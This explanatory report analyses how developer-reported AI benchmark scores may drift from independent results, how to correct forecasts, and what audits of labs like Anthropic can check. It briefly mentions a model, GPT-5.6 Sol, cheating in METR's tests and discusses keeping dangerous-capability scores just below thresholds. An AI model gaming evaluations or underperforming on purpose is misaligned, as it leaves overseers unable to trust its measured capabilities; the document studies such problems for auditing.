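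Light can be an inaccurate measure of GDP as long as the same real growth produces the same increase in light under both kinds of government, after accounting for other differences between the countries. If autocracies grew mainly through industries that give off little light, they would appear to exaggerate their growth even if their figures were honest. An early version of Martinez's paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (April 2018), found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity could not explain the result. The apparent exaggeration was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections, and there is no obvious reason for the link between light and output to change just before an election.

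The comparison also treats democracies' reported growth as accurate. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) used night-time light to look for exaggerated growth within democracies, and found that overstatement tends to precede a rise in support for the government. If democracies overstated growth by 5%, autocracies that reported 35% more growth for the same light would be overstating it by about 42%. Martinez's 35% is therefore best read as how much more autocracies overstate growth than democracies do.

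A similar test for AI would not need matched pairs. METR's time horizon could take the place of night-time light, because developers don't report it. If the same growth in the time horizon went with larger gains in self-reported scores for some companies, or in later years, that would suggest uneven inflation. The test would work only if the true relation between benchmark scores and the time horizon were stable. It wouldn't be if, for instance, newer models had improved more at mathematics than at the software tasks that METR mostly uses. As in Martinez's study, the evidence would be stronger if the excess grew when the incentive to inflate scores did, such as shortly before a company raised money.

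### When the independent evaluator is wrong

The reporting gap is the developer's bias minus the evaluator's, so the drift regression measures the difference between two drifts. If developers' inflation grows by 2 points a year while an evaluator's downward bias grows by 1 point a year, the estimated drift is 3 points a year. If the evaluator's scores instead became inflated at the same rate as the developers', the estimated drift would be zero. Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison on GPQA Diamond would not reveal a systematic bias in its own method.

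Harness differences between evaluators can be as large as any known inflation. According to *Every Eval Ever*, LLaMA 65B has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, a 15-point difference caused by the harness. Strict scoring rules can have a similar effect. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and the older model Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. If its developer had accepted any recognisable answer, the developer's score would have been much higher than Epoch AI's without any exaggeration. Newer models probably follow instructions better, so such gaps would be concentrated in the early years and make inflation appear to fall.

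Technical faults at hosting companies, which are more common for new models, have the opposite effect. In one of Epoch AI's tests, a hosting service never received the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. A second test some months after release would show how much of the gap was temporary. An evaluator can also rerun a few open-weight models every year as a control. Their weights don't change, so any change in their average score that is too large to be chance must come from the testing.

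Evaluators can hide inflation by trying too hard to remove bugs. Epoch AI writes that evaluators who use outside hosts often have to experiment until they can replicate known scores. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting the settings until the result matches the developer's no longer has an independent result, because the gap shrinks whether a bug or exaggeration caused it. Evaluators could avoid this by deciding on the settings in advance and publishing the first result along with the corrected one.

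In the reproduction study in *Every Eval Ever*, researchers could trace discrepancies because they had the individual answers from both runs of each test. They could see that Pythia's score of zero came from blank answers rather than a weak model. On another test, which asks whether two shop listings describe the same product, they found that a change in how the data-processing software ordered rows had led the same recipe to select entirely different questions.

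On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official run and the rerun gave the same score on about 92% of questions. The differences on the rest could be due to chance in how models generate text. Such differences have little effect on the average if they raise and lower scores about equally often. On a test with 1,000 questions, 80 random changes would typically move the score by less than 1 point.

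*Every Eval Ever* is also a public database, with more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Each record can include whether the developer or an independent party ran the test, which is necessary for a drift regression. However, the settings are often missing. For example, 98% of the results have no record of which service ran the model. An analyst could find many candidate pairs there but could confirm few of them as comparable.

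A second independent evaluator can help locate the source of a drift. Suppose developers' scores rise by 3 points a year relative to evaluator A's but by only 1 point a year relative to evaluator B's. Evaluator A's scores must then be falling by 2 points a year relative to B's, so at least part of the apparent drift comes from the evaluators. If developers' scores rose by 3 points a year relative to both, the developers' reporting would be the more likely cause, unless both evaluators had the same growing weakness.

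### Correcting the trend

Once an analyst has an estimate of the drift, the correction is simple:

corrected slope = reported slope − g

The standard error of the corrected trend must include the uncertainty in g. If the estimates of the reported trend and g are independent, their squared standard errors add. For example, if the reported trend is 15 points a year with a standard error of 1, and the estimated drift g is 3 points a year with a standard error of 1.3, the corrected trend is 12 points a year, with a standard error of 1.6 and a 95% interval from 8.8 to 15.2.

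Correcting only the slope understates how much a forecast changes, because today's level needs correcting too. If the reported trend stands at 60%, it will reach 85% in 20 months. If the gap is now 5 points, the corrected trend stands at 55% and will take 30 months to reach 85%, with a range of 24 to 41 months due to uncertainty in the slope. The range extends further above 30 months than below it because the same error in the slope changes the time by more when growth is slow.

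Leaving out a drift because it is not statistically significant would be a mistake, since that treats the drift as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Suppose the estimated drift is 1 point a year, with a standard error of 1.3. Correcting for it gives a slope of 14 points a year and raises the slope's standard error from 1 to 1.6. An analyst with good reason to think that large drifts are rare can move the drift estimate part of the way towards zero, but should say how far and why.

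In real data the two estimates are usually not independent, because the same self-reported scores enter both the trend and the pairs. Resampling accounts for this dependence. The analyst draws models at random from the dataset, with replacement, keeping all of each model's scores together. For each resampled dataset, the analyst re-estimates the gap and its drift, subtracts the estimated gap from every self-reported score, fits a new trend and makes a new forecast. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the forecasts form the interval. Because the gap is subtracted only from self-reported scores, the method also works when the dataset's mix of sources changes over time.

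The correction has to use the same scale as the trend, which for time horizons means doublings. If horizons appear to double every 4 months, or three times a year, and overstatement grows by 0.3 doublings a year, the true rate is 2.7 doublings a year, or one every 4.4 months. If the estimated growth in overstatement has a standard error of 0.2 doublings a year, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is about 3.9 to 5.2 months.

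In a capability index, the correction can be part of the formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D) + s × (c + g × t))

Here s is 1 for a self-reported score and 0 for an independent one, c is the inflation in logits at the start of the series, and g is its growth per year. The fit estimates inflation together with capability and difficulty. It can use every score in the dataset, including those with no matching score from the other source, as long as enough benchmarks and models have scores from both sources to link the two sets. If only some developers inflate their scores, each developer needs its own c and g, and few have enough independent results to estimate them.

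## What can audits add where outsiders cannot rerun the evaluation?

Some of the most quoted measures of AI progress count what happens inside an AI company, such as how much of its research or code comes from AI, so outsiders can't repeat them. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. That evidence is limited, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report by a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as almost wholly dependent on what companies choose to release.

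Nobody can recreate the conditions at Anthropic in February, but an auditor (an independent body with access to a company's records) can check how the company arrived at its figure.

### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated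 how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

The measure counts only work above a cut-off, which makes its growth hard to interpret. Suppose the degree of automation follows a bell curve across tasks. A rise in the share above the cut-off from 1% to 26% in six months then means that the average task moved 1.7 standard deviations towards the cut-off. An equal move in the next six months would bring the share to 85%, whereas extending a straight line through the two published figures gives 51%.

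The cut-off also magnifies any upward bias in the ratings. If the Claude model that assigns the levels rates too high by a constant 0.3 standard deviations, the published 1% and 26% correspond to true shares of 0.4% and 17%, and the true rise is 17 points instead of 25. A change of rater could distort the trend further. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic will publish the measure regularly, and newer versions of Claude may take over the rating.

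Using July's tasks probably also makes the rise look steeper, because people do more of the work that AI makes cheaper. Suppose the work that Claude now leads made up 15% of tasks in February and has since doubled, while everything else stayed the same. It would make up 26% of July's tasks, but an index weighted by February's tasks would have risen only to 15%. If Anthropic instead gives each of the 378 finest categories equal weight, 26% is about 98 categories, and splitting ten of those in two would add nearly 2 percentage points.

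The series is so short that the starting date affects the estimated rate of increase. Soni gives the starting point as 1% in March, which makes the rise 5 percentage points a month instead of 4.2.

Accounting for both the lenient rater and the July task list would reduce the 26% to just under 10%. That would still be a large increase from 0.4%, so we can be fairly confident that the trend is upward, but not about how steep it is.

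### Google's share of new code

Google has reported that AI writes 25%, then 50%, then 75% of its new code. A company can count code automatically, without a model judging each task, but someone still has to decide which code to credit to AI. Suppose AI drafts 80% of new code and engineers rewrite a quarter of it. Counting drafts gives 80%, and counting the lines that survive gives 60%. If Google had switched from counting surviving lines to counting drafts partway through its series, and this added 20 points to the last figure, a consistent series would have ended at 55%, and its average increase would have been 15 points instead of 25. An auditor with access to the counting rule behind each figure could check whether this happened.

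The share also depends on how much code people write, so the published percentages alone don't show how much AI's output has grown. If Google's engineers still write as much as before, a rise from 25% to 75% means that AI's output has grown ninefold. If the total amount of code has stayed the same, AI's output has grown threefold and engineers write a third of what they used to.

Two figures in Anthropic's stock-market filing are similarly hard to reconcile. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average. If Claude's share were exactly 90%, the remaining code per engineer would still be 4.5 times the 2024 average, although the filing describes engineers as spending less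 time writing code by hand. For people to write no more than they did in 2024, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. That is consistent with "more than 90%", but the two figures may also count different things.

Anthropic's headcount also grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so at least four fifths of its current staff joined after the 2024 baseline. If new employees do different work or use AI more, hiring alone would raise the figures.

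### When a low score is more convenient

A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, for example in biology or hacking, because a score above a set threshold can trigger safeguards that cost money and delay a launch. The developer could keep the score down without falsifying anything by giving the model a poor harness or a small computing budget and making little effort to improve the result.

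McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, describe a related practice, in which a company reports results only for a model with its safeguards on. This makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. As a warning from another industry, they cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests to make its diesel cars look cleaner.

If a developer understated every score by the same amount, the estimated growth rate would not change, but the incentive to understate gets stronger as a model approaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and true scores in five successive years are 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. If the developer reports 20%, 30%, 40%, 45% and 45%, the fitted trend is 6.5 percentage points a year instead of 10. An auditor who has results from many models could check whether unusually many scores fall just below a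 threshold.

There is an incentive to do this, but it is not a documented practice. Developers and reviewers can also disagree for more ordinary reasons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This difference in judgement about where the models stood doesn't show that anyone lowered a score.

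Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate the share of research that Claude leads. In its filing, it told investors that Claude's help with building new models strengthens the company's leading position. It also described AI that helps build its successors as a potentially considerable safety risk. A high figure therefore supports the case for both buying the shares and tightening controls.

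### What an auditor can see

If an outsider's rerun differs from the published score by 5 points, the outsider can't tell whether the developer used a better harness, picked its best run or tested another version of the model. An auditor with access to the developer's records can distinguish between these explanations.

With a full list of runs, an auditor can calculate the effect of selection directly. If a developer ran a test five times, scored 71%, 72%, 74%, 75% and 78%, and published the 78%, the published score is 4 points above the average. The list should include tests left off the launch page and unreleased versions of the model. Every run uses computing time, so the auditor can check usage records for runs the developer may have left out.

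The auditor can also ask what rule the company used to choose the published figure and whether it adopted that rule before seeing the results. OpenAI has made public its rule for GPT-6 Astra, which was to report the highest score at any effort setting, but readers can't tell from the launch page alone when OpenAI adopted it. The auditor needs the logs of individual runs to find cheating like what GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

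Developers often change their evaluation methods between releases. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 problems, removed the tool and turned off the model's reasoning mode, and for Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on. Measuring the effect of such a change requires running the old model with the new method. If the old model scores 60% with the old method and 66% with the new one, and its successor scores 76% with the new method, then 6 of the 16 points of apparent progress come from the change in method. Outsiders often can't run this test because the old model is no longer available to them, but the developer may still have it.

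Changing the evaluation method can also hide progress. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice biology benchmark, to open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic. An analyst who combined scores from the two versions into one trend would probably underestimate the improvement.

The nearest thing to such an audit so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of this was due to AI. It worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power. It also saw unreleased models' scores on benchmark tests that no outsider could have rerun. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development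 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that METR had seen these scores.

According to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, METR estimated that capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties. The 1.9 estimate is based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, so any drift in the company's testing would affect it.

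METR acknowledged this kind of problem. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that one of METR's caveats is that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make recent progress look faster. A modest error would be enough to have this effect. Suppose the true pace was constant from March 2024 to October 2026, and an analyst compares growth before and after October 2025 using only the first and last value of each period. If the October 2025 value alone were too low by five months of progress, growth would appear 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it.

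Asking the staff is a poor substitute. In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. That figure describes their own speed, not the pace at which models improve, but it is far from 1.9. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already cited research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

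The public can check little of METR's assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

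This argument is much weaker for an audit of published scores. If a company has already published a score of 78%, an auditor who reports that the average run scored 74% reveals almost nothing about how the company trains its models.

### A design that would measure drift

To measure drift, the auditor has to repeat the same procedure in every release cycle and choose the results at random.

Before each launch, the developer would give the auditor a list of all the results it plans to publish and the rule for choosing each figure. The auditor would randomly select which results to check only after publication. Suppose a developer publishes 40 results and inflates four of them. If the auditor checks five, the chance of finding at least one inflated result is 43%. If the same happens over four releases, the chance rises to 89%, so even a small sample would make inflation risky.

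The developer would have to preserve the model, questions, prompts, harness, scoring program and raw answers. The auditor would then rerun each selected test twice, first with the developer's setup, to reveal selective reporting and errors, and then with a fixed standard harness.

The auditor should publish every gap, including those of zero, so that the average doesn't depend on which gaps make news.

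Such a programme would need to be fairly large. If ten developers each released four models a year and the auditor checked five results per release, the auditor would have 400 matched pairs after two years. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, as on GPQA Diamond, and gaps from the same release have a correlation of 0.3. The drift regression could then reliably detect a drift as small as about 1.2 points a year. With a standard deviation of 10.8 points, as in Donahue's data, the smallest drift it could reliably detect would be 3.9 points a year. Matching the settings closely would therefore help more than doubling the number of pairs would.

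An auditor could use a similar method to check the share of research that Claude leads. It would draw 200 tasks from the company's records for February and 200 from those for August, remove the dates and have people rate them in mixed order. If the shares were again 1% and 26%, the rise of 25 points would have a margin of error of about 6 points, small enough to distinguish it from a rise of 15. The auditor could also have the old and new Claude raters score the same tasks to see whether the new one gives higher ratings.

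The auditor should also choose the dates that a company's figures cover. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Soni. When work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which makes the figure conservative. But a company that picks the week could pick a favourable one next time. An auditor could prevent this by drawing the week at random.

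### What developers disclose now

Few published results come with the records that such an audit would need. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring measure for the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and 96.5% lacked at least one. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the output length limit from 95.6%. Results on agentic benchmarks always omitted the plan and limits of the evaluation. Even for GPT-5, a leading model, 95% of the 213 results lacked basic settings.

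Reuel and colleagues also looked for links to a preregistration, a plan that the tester files before running the test, and found none for any of the 635 benchmarks. Companies' own reports may contain some of the details missing from the database, but an analyst comparing thousands of scores depends on databases like this one.

The STREAM standard of McCaslin and colleagues shows how developers could better report results on benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies advised on it. It asks developers to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the techniques used to bring out the model's abilities, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It also asks for representative statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. If developers reported both, readers could subtract the mean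 from the maximum for each release and see whether picking the best run inflates scores more than it used to.

To help expose understatement, developers should also say which results would prove their conclusion wrong, whether they registered those criteria in advance, and how they expect near-future models to perform. If publishing a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer can instead show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

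A developer could score well on STREAM by describing a weak test thoroughly, because STREAM assesses only the reporting. Its checklist includes the number of runs but not a record of each one. Following STREAM would make an audit easier but would not replace it.

### What laws and pledges cover

A legally required audit doesn't necessarily cover benchmark scores. The value of state legislation on AI audits here, such as Illinois SB 315, depends on whether the auditor must check published results or only whether a developer follows its own safety plan. A company could follow its plan fully and still publish the best of 20 runs. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Rules like these could make auditors more trustworthy, but they don't require any developer to have a score checked.

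Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with no legal force at the White House on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could treat the production of evaluation results as one of those internal controls, but a company could meet all three commitments without anyone rerunning a test.

Anthropic's pledge to embed outside evaluators comes closer. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that evaluators from several organisations would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. Their tasks would include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key metrics such as the share of research that Claude leads. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pledged to match the commitment. McCandlish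 explained that METR's assessment is separate from this arrangement and began well before it.

The pledge therefore covers one of the internal series by name, but monitoring a metric can mean anything from reading the company's calculation to repeating it with a different rater. The pledge also doesn't specifically promise a check of the benchmark scores on launch pages. For a drift audit, the evaluators would need the right to choose which results to check and to publish any gaps they find without the company's consent. METR did not have that right for the evidence behind its conclusions.
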